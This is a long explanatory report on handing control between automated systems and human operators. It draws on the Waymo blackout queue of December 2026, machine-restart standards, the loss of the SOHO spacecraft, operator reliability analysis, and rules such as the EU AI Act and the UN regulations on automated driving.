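The assumed rate of questions is probably too high for December 20. If Waymo's cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and 5:55 p.m., they averaged about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation, ten assistants giving 30-second answers could have kept up, so the real queue must have had some other cause. The questions may have bunched together after 5 p.m., or answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds because the assistants were looking at jammed intersections. At 3 minutes per answer, 70 assistants could answer only 23 questions a minute. Some cars were probably also sending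 questions about the traffic jams around them, which other stalled Waymos had contributed to.

### Fewer questions and shared answers

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and its main remedy was to reduce their number. It now marks an area as blacked out so that the cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, says the company can now message the whole fleet, after which cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

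Dropping a question is cheaper than hiring 70 more people, but it removes a check that existed for a reason. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. A car that treats such an intersection as an ordinary four-way stop, without asking anyone, could drive against an officer's signal. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 partly because of how its cars handled manually controlled intersections. Before dropping a question, a designer should look at the past answers. If assistants said yes 999 times in 1,000 and the remaining case was not dangerous, the question probably adds little.

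A message to the whole fleet also replaces hundreds of separate answers with one person's judgement. On a smaller scale, an assistant could look at one intersection and answer for every car that reaches it in the next ten minutes. If five cars shared each answer, assistants would have 80% fewer questions to handle.

Group decisions also spread mistakes. The assistant in the school bus case misled one car, but a shared answer could have sent several past the bus. Sharing is safer for facts that stay true for a while, such as "this signal has no power", than for judgements that can be out of date in seconds, such as "the way is clear".

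### Priorities and spare staff

SFCTA reports that Waymo has also created a form of triage to decide which problems its staff deal with first. Triage can move delay to where it does least harm, though the amount of work stays the same. If 5% of questions in the example queue are urgent and go straight to the front, their wait falls from 2.4 minutes to almost nothing, while the other questions wait only about 8 seconds longer.

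It is hard to tell which cars are urgent. A stalled car may not detect that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it. On December 20, the people who knew which cars were urgent were on hold. Triage therefore depends on someone answering the hotline.

More staff would help with every kind of question, including ones designers didn't expect. But the 829 cars in the example would need about 118 assistants, or one for every 7 cars. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 would need more than 400 on duty, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. A California bill, SB 1246, would set ratios of remote operators to cars (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). A ratio based on ordinary demand would not have prevented the December queue, and staffing for a blackout would be expensive.

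On-call staff are a cheaper option if they can start within minutes. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports that the company claims to have strengthened its "surge-staffing" but has not given numbers. At a hearing, its representatives also declined to say when it would be able to respond faster.

### Stopping the whole fleet

When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the company can stop the service. On December 20, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Parked cars send few requests, and they don't add to congestion the way cars stuck at intersections do.

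A fleet-wide stop works better if it comes early, while the cars can still reach a parking space. Waymo waited nearly an hour after the surge began. Its staff told the hearing that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and that Waymo had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The second reason is fair, since stopping service strands people on a night when other transport is also disrupted. But Waymo could have refused new trips while finishing those already under way.

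Waymo now has an automatic alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. The alert could also trigger a limit for the fleet, similar to the recovery budget for a single machine. For example, Waymo could stop accepting new trips in the area when the average wait passes 30 seconds, and park empty cars when it passes a minute. Waymo has not published such a rule.

### The critics' replies

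In its January filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its new rules. But at the hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, said, "Absolutely we did not perform well," as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Critics doubt that fixing the response to dark signals is enough. Philip Koopman argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, with a backup for catastrophic failures. Koopman's objection is harder for Waymo to answer, because the new blackout message removes only one type of question.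 An earthquake would raise many others, about rubble, crowds and closed bridges, and might also cut the connection to the assistants.

Under rules California tightened in 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Officials can also order companies to direct their fleets out of an emergency area within two minutes, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. These emergency provisions took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert. They cover the hotline and clearing an area, but addressing the queue of cars asking for help would take a limit on how long a car may wait for its own assistant.

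### Other fleet stoppages in 2026

Three days after those provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the July 4 fireworks, and several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes. Some reportedly ran out of battery. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and that some removals took three to four hours. Remote assistants can't recharge a battery, so a fleet also needs enough people who can reach the cars. The mayor asked the state to make companies keep disabled cars out of travel lanes, adapt their service during emergencies, share live data with cities, and prove in tests that they can handle large events.

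The year's largest comparable stoppage was in Wuhan, China, where more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the evening of March 31, some in the middle lanes of fast elevated roads. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within 5 minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some people were inside for nearly two hours, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

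The Chinese news site ifeng attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's computers, which made the cars stop where they were, but its article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives no source for this. Baidu had not published a detailed cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If ifeng is right, more remote assistants would not have helped, because the cars could not reach them. A draft Chinese national standard from June would require a car to handle the loss of remote assistance using its onboard system.

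Waymo has since stopped its fleet earlier. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm on November 18, 2026. It had already reduced the number of cars on the road, but at least five still got stuck on flooded streets, according to the mayor. One passenger's car stood in a flooded intersection through half an hour of failed attempts to move it before staff remotely got it into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Five days later, Waymo paused the service at 4 a.m. because more storms were forecast, Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports. The December power cut was not forecast, but Waymo still had about five hours between the first dark traffic signals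 and the surge in questions.

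## Who may restart the machine, and when?

Once the operator has opened the spare cooling line and the temperature has stopped rising, the danger has passed, but the reactor isn't back in operation. In their survey of robotics, Gao and colleagues distinguish three outcomes, and achieving one does not guarantee the next. Safe-state recovery removes the immediate hazard, task recovery restores the conditions for reaching the goal, and task resumption continues the work.

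| Achievement | In the reactor | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No immediate hazard | The spare line is open and the temperature is falling | The spare line may be too small for full production, or the heat may have spoiled the batch |
| The task can continue | The main pump works again and a sample of the batch is good | The feed valve may still be in manual mode, so the controller could not move it |
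| The task has resumed | The controller is running the feed and the temperature is steady | The repair may fail under full load |

Restarting the software is also different from recovering the plant. A controller can reload its saved plan in seconds, but according to Gao and colleagues, it needs fresh observations before it can reuse the plan. If the reactor's controller stopped at 14:05 and resumed an hour later from its saved data, it would have an old temperature reading and no record that anyone had opened the spare line.

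### Why reset and start are separate

Factory machinery has detailed rules about restarting. Suppose a worker opens a guard to clear a jam, the machine stops, and a colleague closes the guard. If closing it restarted the machine, the worker might still be inside. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, covers this kind of hazard. ANSI's *ISO 13849-1:2023* gives the example of a safety function that keeps the machine from restarting when someone closes the guard.

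According to *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a forum post that reproduces the clause from an earlier edition, a machine stopped by a safeguard must stay stopped until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person must then perform a manual reset, a separate and deliberate action. The reset can work only if every safeguard is operating. It must not move anything by itself, but it allows the control system to accept a separate start command.

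A person uses the reset to confirm that the danger zone is clear and the safeguards work, and the start command to run the machine. Keeping the two separate also prevents a single accidental action from starting the machine. A comparison by the consultancy IBF shows that the 2023 edition still has separate clauses for reset and restart.

The reset button must be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is out of sight, one solution is a second button inside it. Someone has to walk in, press that button, and then press the outer one within a limited time.

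DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's workplace accident insurers, adds that the control system must look for a change in the reset button's signal. Otherwise a worker could tape the button down, and every stop would reset itself. The new edition also requires designers to give people as little reason as possible to defeat safeguards. A reset that takes ten minutes after every minor stop will probably tempt someone to find a way round it.

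IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), better known as IEC 60204-1, is a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It treats resetting an emergency stop and restarting the machine as separate steps. It also defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 leaves the power on. Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. After a category 2 stop, an unwanted start command could move the machine at once, because it still has power.

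A machine may sometimes resume without a reset. According to Gao and colleagues, the guidance for robots that work beside people allows a robot to stop while someone is close and resume automatically under defined conditions. This stop is only a pause, like a recloser lockout that a timer can clear. According to Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, the machine's designer decides from the risk analysis whether a separate start is needed after a reset.

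### Restarting a process plant

ISO 13849-1 covers safety functions that a machine needs more than once a year. For rarer demands, such as those in the process industry, it refers designers to the IEC 61508 series. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, a safety system that has shut down a process must keep it shut down until someone resets it, unless the plant's safety specification provides otherwise.

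The example reactor's controller can restart its pump automatically up to six times without breaking these rules, because an ordinary pump trip is different from a stop ordered by a safety system, and nobody should be working on the pump while the controller is still trying to restart it. Once the controller calls the operator, someone may go to the pump and open it. Automatic restarts must therefore end when the waiting state begins, even if the voltage returns to normal a minute later.

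A software block alone is poor protection for someone with a hand inside the pump. Under US workplace rules, each person working on a machine puts a personal lock on the switch that cuts its power, and normally only that person may remove the lock. The operator in the control room may have the authority to restart the reactor but cannot restart the pump until every lock is off.

Remote operation makes it harder to be sure that nobody is in danger. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 emergency-stop standard, states that a person can reset an emergency stop only at the place where someone triggered it. The European Union's machinery regulation lets a remote supervisor start an autonomous mobile machine only if the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. A camera may meet the visibility requirement,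 but the supervisor still needs to know whether someone could be outside its view.

### The loss of contact with SOHO

Restarting a machine too soon can make a failure worse, as it did with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun for NASA and the European Space Agency. On the evening of June 24, 1998, SOHO entered its emergency mode twice. Each time, the ground team tried to return it to normal without noticing that a gyroscope it depended on had stopped. After the second attempt, SOHO entered emergency mode again, and controllers lost contact about five minutes later. NASA/ESA (1998), the final report of a joint investigation board, attributes the loss to errors on the ground and not to any fault in the spacecraft.

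SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll, the rotation about the axis that points at the Sun. In emergency mode, simple electronics kept it facing the Sun and used Gyro A to control the roll. Gyro B checked whether the spacecraft was rolling too fast. Only commands from the ground could end emergency mode, and the main computer also used Gyro A during the recovery from it.

Gyros wear out, so the team had changed its command sequences to use them less. According to ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, these changes followed the decision to extend the mission. One faulty sequence stopped Gyro A without re-enabling the software that would spin it up in an emergency. Another left Gyro B reading 20 times too high, which triggered the first emergency.

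| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:16 p.m. | Gyro B's false reading triggers the emergency mode |
| 9:25 p.m. | The team begins recovery, and later corrects Gyro B's setting |
| 10:20 p.m. | The computer takes control, using Gyro A |
| 10:34 p.m. | Thrusters start to spin the spacecraft |
| 10:35 p.m. | Gyro B detects the spin and triggers the emergency mode |
| 11:21 p.m. | The team begins recovery again |
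| 11:53 p.m. | The team switches Gyro B off |
| 12:20 a.m. | The computer takes control, again using Gyro A |
| 12:35 a.m. | Thrusters start to spin the spacecraft again |
| 12:38 a.m. | SOHO points too far from the Sun and enters the emergency mode |
| 12:43 a.m. | Controllers lose contact |

A working gyro reads slightly wrong even when the spacecraft is still, so the computer subtracts a known error from each reading. Gyro A had stopped and read exactly zero, so after the subtraction SOHO appeared to be turning very slowly. Over 15 minutes, this false turn added up to about 0.15 degrees, based on the correction value in the board's timeline, and the computer fired thrusters to undo it. The thrusters made SOHO roll, but Gyro A still read zero. Gyro B detected the roll 44 seconds after it began.

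### Wrong diagnosis and time pressure

Gyro A now showed no roll, while Gyro B showed a changing roll. The team quickly decided that Gyro B was faulty, perhaps because it had given false readings earlier that evening, although the board does not give this as the reason. The thrusters were firing and the Sun sensor's readings were changing while Gyro A stayed at zero. Nobody compared these signals with Gyro A's reading, which could have shown that Gyro A was the one to doubt.

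The team then switched off the instrument that had detected the problem the first time and repeated the same recovery with the same gyro still stopped. People, like automatic controllers, can evidently keep retrying a remedy that cannot work. Standard procedure required a formal review before anyone declared such an important part faulty, but nobody held one.

The recovery instructions also required the team to confirm that Gyro A was spinning and to examine the last three sets of readings SOHO had stored before the emergency. The team did neither. The board concluded that checking Gyro A at any time in those five hours would have prevented the loss.

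Engineers designed the emergency mode to last at least 48 hours so that people would have time to understand a problem. The team started its first recovery after 2 hours and 9 minutes and its second after 46 minutes. Waiting alone might not have been enough, because the mode was unstable without Gyro A. But the team had plenty of time to check whether one gyro was spinning.

The hurry came mainly from the schedule. The team had previously split this kind of work into blocks that each fit within a 12-hour day shift. This time it ran the work as one continuous sequence, with no extra staff and no spare time, at the start of a busy week. When the second emergency began, an engineer from SOHO's manufacturer was investigating why two simulators gave different results for an upcoming manoeuvre and also dealing with a scientist's request about an instrument. Nobody ordered the team to set the plan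 aside and understand the problems first.

Engineers later regained control of SOHO. By December 1998, it was observing the Sun with all its instruments on, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998). The commands had been changed to save the gyros, but SOHO no longer had a spare roll gyro, so recovering from another emergency would be riskier.

### Checks before returning control

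Before returning the reactor to automatic control, the operator should confirm four things:

1. Someone has found the cause and dealt with it.
2. The readings are new and agree with one another.
3. Every safeguard that someone switched off is on again.
4. A named person has taken responsibility for the return, aloud or in the log.

An operator who finds one cause may still have missed another. SOHO's team correctly traced the first emergency to Gyro B's wrong setting, then stopped looking for other causes. Zhu and colleagues apply a stricter test to their software agents, counting a task as complete only if it would be complete under every explanation that still fits the evidence. If either a worn bearing or a damaged cable could explain the pump's high current, the operator should return control only after ruling out one and fixing the other, or fixing both. Some faults never reappear during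 testing, so the plant may have to restart without a confirmed cause. The operator could then run at a reduced feed rate and forbid automatic restarts until the pump has run normally for a day.

New readings should cover equipment settings as well as temperatures and flows. After the loss of SOHO, engineers discovered that three of its four battery discharge regulators had been disconnected for months. The board found no evidence that this caused the loss of control, though it may have shortened the final transmission. The board recommended that controllers check the spacecraft's configuration before any critical activity.

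Temporary bypasses are easy to forget because operators often have a good reason to use them. A low-flow alarm that trips a pump would prevent the pump from starting, since the flow is zero beforehand, so operators bypass it for the first few seconds. If the bypass stays on, the reactor loses that protection. A timer can remove a startup bypass automatically, and the control system can block the return to automatic mode while any other bypass remains.

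Stating who has control prevents two people, or a person and a machine, from each leaving the job to the other. Pilots do this aloud, with one announcing the transfer and the other confirming it. In the reactor, the operator could select automatic mode, wait for the panel to show that the controller has accepted it, and record the time. The board found that SOHO's operation lacked clear leadership in emergencies and recommended defining who has the authority to decide what happens next when a procedure runs into a problem. For the reactor, the operator on duty could approve an ordinary restart, but a decision to disable a safeguard would need a second person who is not trying to meet the production schedule.

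### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

A handoff needs a gap between the condition that gives control to a person and the condition that lets the machine restart. Without one, control could pass back and forth between them. Control engineers call this gap hysteresis. A household thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, because if it used 20 for both, the heating could switch on and off every few seconds.

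Suppose the reactor normally runs 60 degrees below its temperature limit, and its controller calls the operator when the temperature comes within 45 degrees of the limit. If the controller could take over again at the same point, control might pass back and forth several times a minute as the sensor reading varied by one degree. The system could instead require the temperature to stay at least 55 degrees below the limit for 30 minutes before the panel accepts the operator's command to return control. The controller would not take over without that command.

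Calling the operator unnecessarily wastes a few minutes, but returning control to the automatic controller too early can start a second emergency just as the operator has moved on to something else. The controller has also just failed, so a normal temperature is weaker evidence that it can control the machine than the same reading was before the fault.

ThriftyDAgger, a robot-training method, uses a separate threshold for returning control to the robot. The robot hands control to a person when a situation is unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failing the task is high. It takes control back when its proposed action agrees with the person's and the estimated risk falls below a second threshold. Ten people tested the method by playing a memory card game while supervising simulated robots that inserted pegs. The robots completed more tasks, and the people did better at the game, than with the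 next-best method. The test evaluated the whole method, so it does not show how much the second threshold contributed. The method estimates the risk of failing the task, not the risk of injury, so it can't replace a safety system.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes a software agent that doesn't check whether a problem is solved before returning control to its fast controller. When the fast controller starts repeating itself, a slower language model takes over for two actions, and then the fast controller resumes. Another repetition triggers another takeover. This may be efficient when a wasted action does little harm, but in the reactor, each premature return would use up some of the time left before the temperature reached its limit.

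The threshold for returning control to the machine can also be too strict. An operator who must run one of ten reactors by hand for six hours after a minor fault has less attention for the other nine.

### What a reset does to the recovery budget

A tired operator who presses reset without fixing anything may give the controller another six restarts. In the earlier example, where no number of restarts will clear a third of pump trips, six more restarts after six failures have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of working.

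The time wasted on more restarts does more harm. Suppose the operator reaches the panel at minute 7 and presses reset immediately. Six more restarts take until minute 11. Only 4 minutes then remain before the last useful moment to act, but the operator still needs 8 minutes to understand the fault, choose a response and carry it out.

A reset should let the machine try again without restoring the full number of restart attempts. If nobody has repaired anything, the operator could authorise one attempt at a time, with the number of earlier failures shown beside the button. If someone has replaced the pump, those failures are no longer good evidence of whether the next attempt will succeed. Restoring the full number of attempts is then reasonable once the new pump has run normally for the set period.

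Chen and colleagues are stricter with their software agents. Nothing can refill the agents' recovery pool during a job, permission to recover gives an agent no new powers, and the system checks the result against the task's original definition of success. A reactor runs for years, so its pool must be refillable, but refilling it should be a recorded decision separate from the reset.

The plant should also count emergencies and keep that count through every reset. In March 1998, SOHO's team cut short its recovery from one emergency and caused another. The spacecraft suffered no lasting harm, and the board thought this had given the team false confidence. Problems with ground software had triggered both emergencies, but the team put off a recommended review of its software and procedures because other work had higher priority. The first emergency on June 24 was the third in four months. A rule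 requiring a review after the third emergency would have stopped the team before its first recovery attempt that evening.

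## How can a designer show that the handoff will work?

The loss of contact with SOHO shows that people who have enough time may still use it badly. A designer also needs an estimate of how often the person will fail, and a way to test that estimate.

### The operator's failure probability

Engineers in the process industry often make this estimate with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They multiply the frequency of a fault by each safeguard's probability of failing when needed. A safeguard counts only if it works independently of the original fault and of the other safeguards.

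Engineers commonly assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* allows this figure only if the alarm shares no transmitters, valves, networks or input and output cards with whatever caused the problem. Companies usually also require enough time for the operator to respond, an unmistakable alarm, tests of that alarm, a written procedure and regular practice.

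IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, limits how much a designer can count on the operator. The designer must assume that an ordinary control system, including its alarms, fails at least one time in ten, however good the operator is. To claim a lower failure rate, the company must build and maintain the equipment to the standard's requirements for safety systems.

The 2016 edition also limits how many safeguards can rely on the ordinary control system. An engineer can count two if the fault started elsewhere, and one if the control system caused it. The example reactor's automatic recovery and its alarm would already make two. If the control system had closed the cooling valve, the engineer could count only one of them. LOPA is optional, since IEC (2016) describes it in an informative annex alongside other methods.

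A failure probability of 0.1 is probably optimistic for the reactor. A 2001 handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US industry body, lists published values from 1 (certain failure) to 0.1 for a simple, well-documented action with 10 minutes to respond. With 40 minutes, the range is 0.1 to 0.01. The reactor's operator has 10 minutes and must find out what has failed, which is not a simple action.

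Such a task is harder when switches or valves look alike, the operator has other tasks at the same time, more people are involved, or the work requires any judgement or calculation (Process Improvement Institute, 2011). Most tasks in a chemical plant are fairly simple by these measures, but an operator responding to an alarm almost always has something else to do as well. Nuisance alarms and alarm floods, which *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* discusses, also make the operator less dependable.

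### The calculation for the reactor

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once a year, and each safeguard fails as often as the table shows.

| Stage | How often it fails | Events that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Once a year | 1 a year |
| Automatic recovery | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10 years |
| Operator | 1 time in 10 | 1 in 100 years |
| Shutdown system | 1 time in 100 | 1 in 10,000 years |

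The temperature would therefore exceed its limit once in 10,000 years (1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year). If the operator failed half the time, it would happen once in 2,000 years, and with no operator, once in 1,000 years.

The controller would call the operator only once every ten years, so many operators at that reactor would never receive a real call. These calls would be too rare to give operators practice or to confirm the 0.1.

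### When safeguards share a part

Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities is correct only if the failure of one safeguard doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Suppose the controller, the operator's alarm and the shutdown system all rely on one temperature sensor, and in 1 of every 100 cooling failures that sensor is stuck at a normal reading. In those cases, the controller does nothing, no alarm sounds, and the shutdown system does not act.

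| Arrangement | Temperature exceeds its limit |
|---|---|
| Every safeguard has its own sensor | Once in 10,000 years |
| Controller and operator share a sensor | Once in about 5,000 years |
| All three share a sensor | Once in about 99 years |

A single sensor that is right 99% of the time makes the accident about 100 times as likely. Giving the shutdown system its own sensor removes most of the extra risk.

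Similarly, if two operators read the same frozen screen, both will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. Adding a second operator to check the first may therefore not reduce the chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor both set off MCAS and produced the misleading warnings that the pilots had to interpret.

Safeguards can also depend on the same limited time. Suppose that in a quarter of its failed recoveries, the controller takes so long that the operator's failure rate rises from 10% to 50%. The operator's overall failure rate then doubles to 20%. An engineer who assessed the controller and the operator separately in a LOPA would miss this.

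### Five ways to test the handoff

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human reliability analysis | Which steps are likely to go wrong, before anyone builds the plant | Estimates vary widely between analysts |
| Timed simulator trial | How long crews take and how many succeed | Participants expect a fault |
| Unannounced drill | Whether people notice a call during ordinary work | Costly, and less of a surprise each time |
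| Fault injection | Whether alarms, displays and fallbacks work when parts fail | Covers only faults that someone thought of |
| Field records | How real staff respond to real faults | Rare calls take decades to accumulate |

In human reliability analysis, an analyst divides the operator's job into steps, estimates the chance of an error at each, and adjusts the estimates for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the displays. Kosmowski (2009) discusses using it alongside LOPA, where an estimate for the particular task can replace the standard 0.1 probability of failure.

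In the reactor, an analyst might give the operator a 2% chance of missing the alarm, a 5% chance of misdiagnosing the fault and a 1% chance of opening the wrong valve. Together these give a failure rate of about 8%, which is within the 10% allowance. If an alarm flood doubles the chance of misdiagnosis, the total rises to about 13% and exceeds the allowance. The result depends heavily on a judgement on which careful analysts could differ.

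Simulator trials replace that judgement with observation, but even a modest claim requires many of them. To show with 95% confidence that operators fail no more than one time in ten, a designer needs 29 successes in a row, or 45 in 46 trials. Fourteen successes in a row would show only that operators fail no more than about one time in five.

Real calls happen too rarely to provide the missing data. One reactor would take about 290 years to produce 29 of them. A company with 50 identical reactors could collect that many in about six years, but it would be averaging over different crews and control rooms. Records are more useful for smaller events that happen often. For example, a designer can use them to measure how long operators take to acknowledge an alarm.

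Unannounced drills test whether the operator notices the call. An instructor can send a simulated fault to the panel on an ordinary shift while a colleague looks after the real plant. In a 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots handled familiar emergencies less well when the emergencies came unexpectedly, so a designer who relies only on scheduled trials will probably overestimate the operators. The drill needs safeguards, because an operator who believes the fault is real might shut a real valve.

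In fault injection, a test engineer deliberately causes a fault, or feeds the system a false signal, to see how the whole chain responds. For the reactor, the engineer could trip the pump while freezing the temperature reading, crash the operator's display, or make the controller falsely report success. The test should also check that the shutdown begins on time if nobody answers.

The fault should be the original cause and not only one of its effects. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS reproduced only the effect.

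The automatic parts of a handoff are easy to test repeatedly. The shutdown system needs 299 successes in a row to support a failure rate of 1 in 100 with the same confidence, and a test rig can run those tests unattended. The person is the hardest part to test, which may be why so many of the studies of language-model controllers stopped at the handoff.

### How well do predictions match real crews?

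Nuclear researchers have compared predictions from human reliability analysis (HRA) with the performance of licensed crews. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data, Halden Reactor Project Lessons Learned* (2018) describes the International HRA Empirical Study, in which 13 teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform in a simulator in Halden, Norway, and 14 crews then ran the scenarios. The analysts estimated failure probabilities and described what would make each task difficult.

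One scenario was a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water leak into the steam system. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and isolate it. In the simple version, 13 of the 14 crews did this in time. In a harder version, a second fault hid the usual radiation signals, and half the crews missed the time limit. Both versions required the same basic action, so a single failure probability for "isolate the generator" would have been badly wrong in one of them.

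The analysts' numbers often differed by a factor of ten or more for the same action. Their descriptions of what would cause difficulty were generally more useful, although some missed how the crews would go wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the study's overall conclusions, and no method was clearly best.

The teams' estimates may have differed because the teams used different methods. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) examined this in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, with crews at an American plant's simulator, by having more than one team apply the same method. Teams that shared a method still produced different estimates, often because they had understood the task differently.

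The simulator results came from too few crews to establish small failure probabilities either, but they could show that a task was hard when analysts had considered it easy. Human reliability analysis therefore seems better suited to choosing which scenarios to test than to proving that an operator meets the 0.1 figure.

### How regulators validate a nuclear control room

The most thorough published procedure for this kind of testing comes from the nuclear industry. NRC staff use the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) to review how a control room's designers have provided for its operators. It covers 12 subjects, from lessons learned at earlier plants to monitoring performance after the new one opens. The main test of the finished design is integrated system validation, and O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) set out a method for it in *Integrated System Validation*.

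1. The designer chooses a range of scenarios. They must include the human actions that matter most to safety, failures of instruments and displays, and conditions known to make work difficult, such as heavy workload.
2. The designer sets the criteria for passing before the test begins.
3. Several crews run the scenarios on a simulator that closely matches the control room. They resemble the plant's future staff, use its real procedures, and did not help to design it.
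4. Observers measure the plant's condition, the crew's actions and their timing, what the crew understood, and how heavy the workload was.
5. The designer investigates every problem, corrects the serious ones and tests the corrections.

Testers can address the main weakness of takeover time by measuring what the crew understood. In the reactor example, a tester could pause the simulator at minute 12 and ask the crew which pump had failed and whether the spare line was open. A crew that cut the feed in time but could not answer would have met the time limit partly by luck.

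Making the displays fail in the test, as well as the pump, is just as important. A test in which every screen works shows only that the operators can handle a fault when they have good information. The steam-generator scenario suggests that without good information, successes could fall from 13 in 14 to 7 in 14.

Validation tests usually involve too few crews to measure a failure rate of one in ten. Passing shows that trained people can do the job with that equipment and that the testers found no serious flaw. The tests are expensive because they require a full simulator and days of several crews' time, but a small chemical plant could copy most of the procedure with a screen mock-up, three crews and a list of faults that the designers have not shown the crews.

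### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The law requires much less than this. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against trusting it too much, override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

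These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Chemical production is not on the list, so the example reactor's controller might not be covered.

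Article 14 does not specify how long a person must have to respond, how many systems one person may oversee, or how a provider should show that the oversight works. A provider might comply with a stop button that nobody can reach in time. The required safe state is much easier to provide for software that ranks job applications than for a reactor that is still generating heat.

### Guidance on AI in industrial plants

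The most relevant official advice on plant controllers is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

The agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise plants to set thresholds for switching back and to include the AI's new kinds of failure in their safety procedures. They conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. This would rule out using a language model as the reactor's shutdown system, but it is more compatible with designs like those of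 Vyas and colleagues, in which a model proposes a remedy that must pass conventional checks before it is allowed.

In voluntary guidance, the agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend thresholds, separate sensors and pauses at which a person can step in. They do not say how long a pause should last, what failure rate is acceptable for the person, or what should happen if nobody responds. Their testing advice covers the AI system and the equipment around it but includes no trial of an operator taking over.

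### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations are two texts with largely the same technical content. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including EU members and Japan, and is binding in those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in that group decides through its own process whether to adopt it, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

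Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

The UN rules separate automated driving features that need a person as a fallback from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that needs a fallback person must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the term that Smith regretted.

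A manufacturer must show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer does this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and on-road monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a UN report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a technology that is still changing, but two manufacturers could test their handoffs in very different ways and both win approval.

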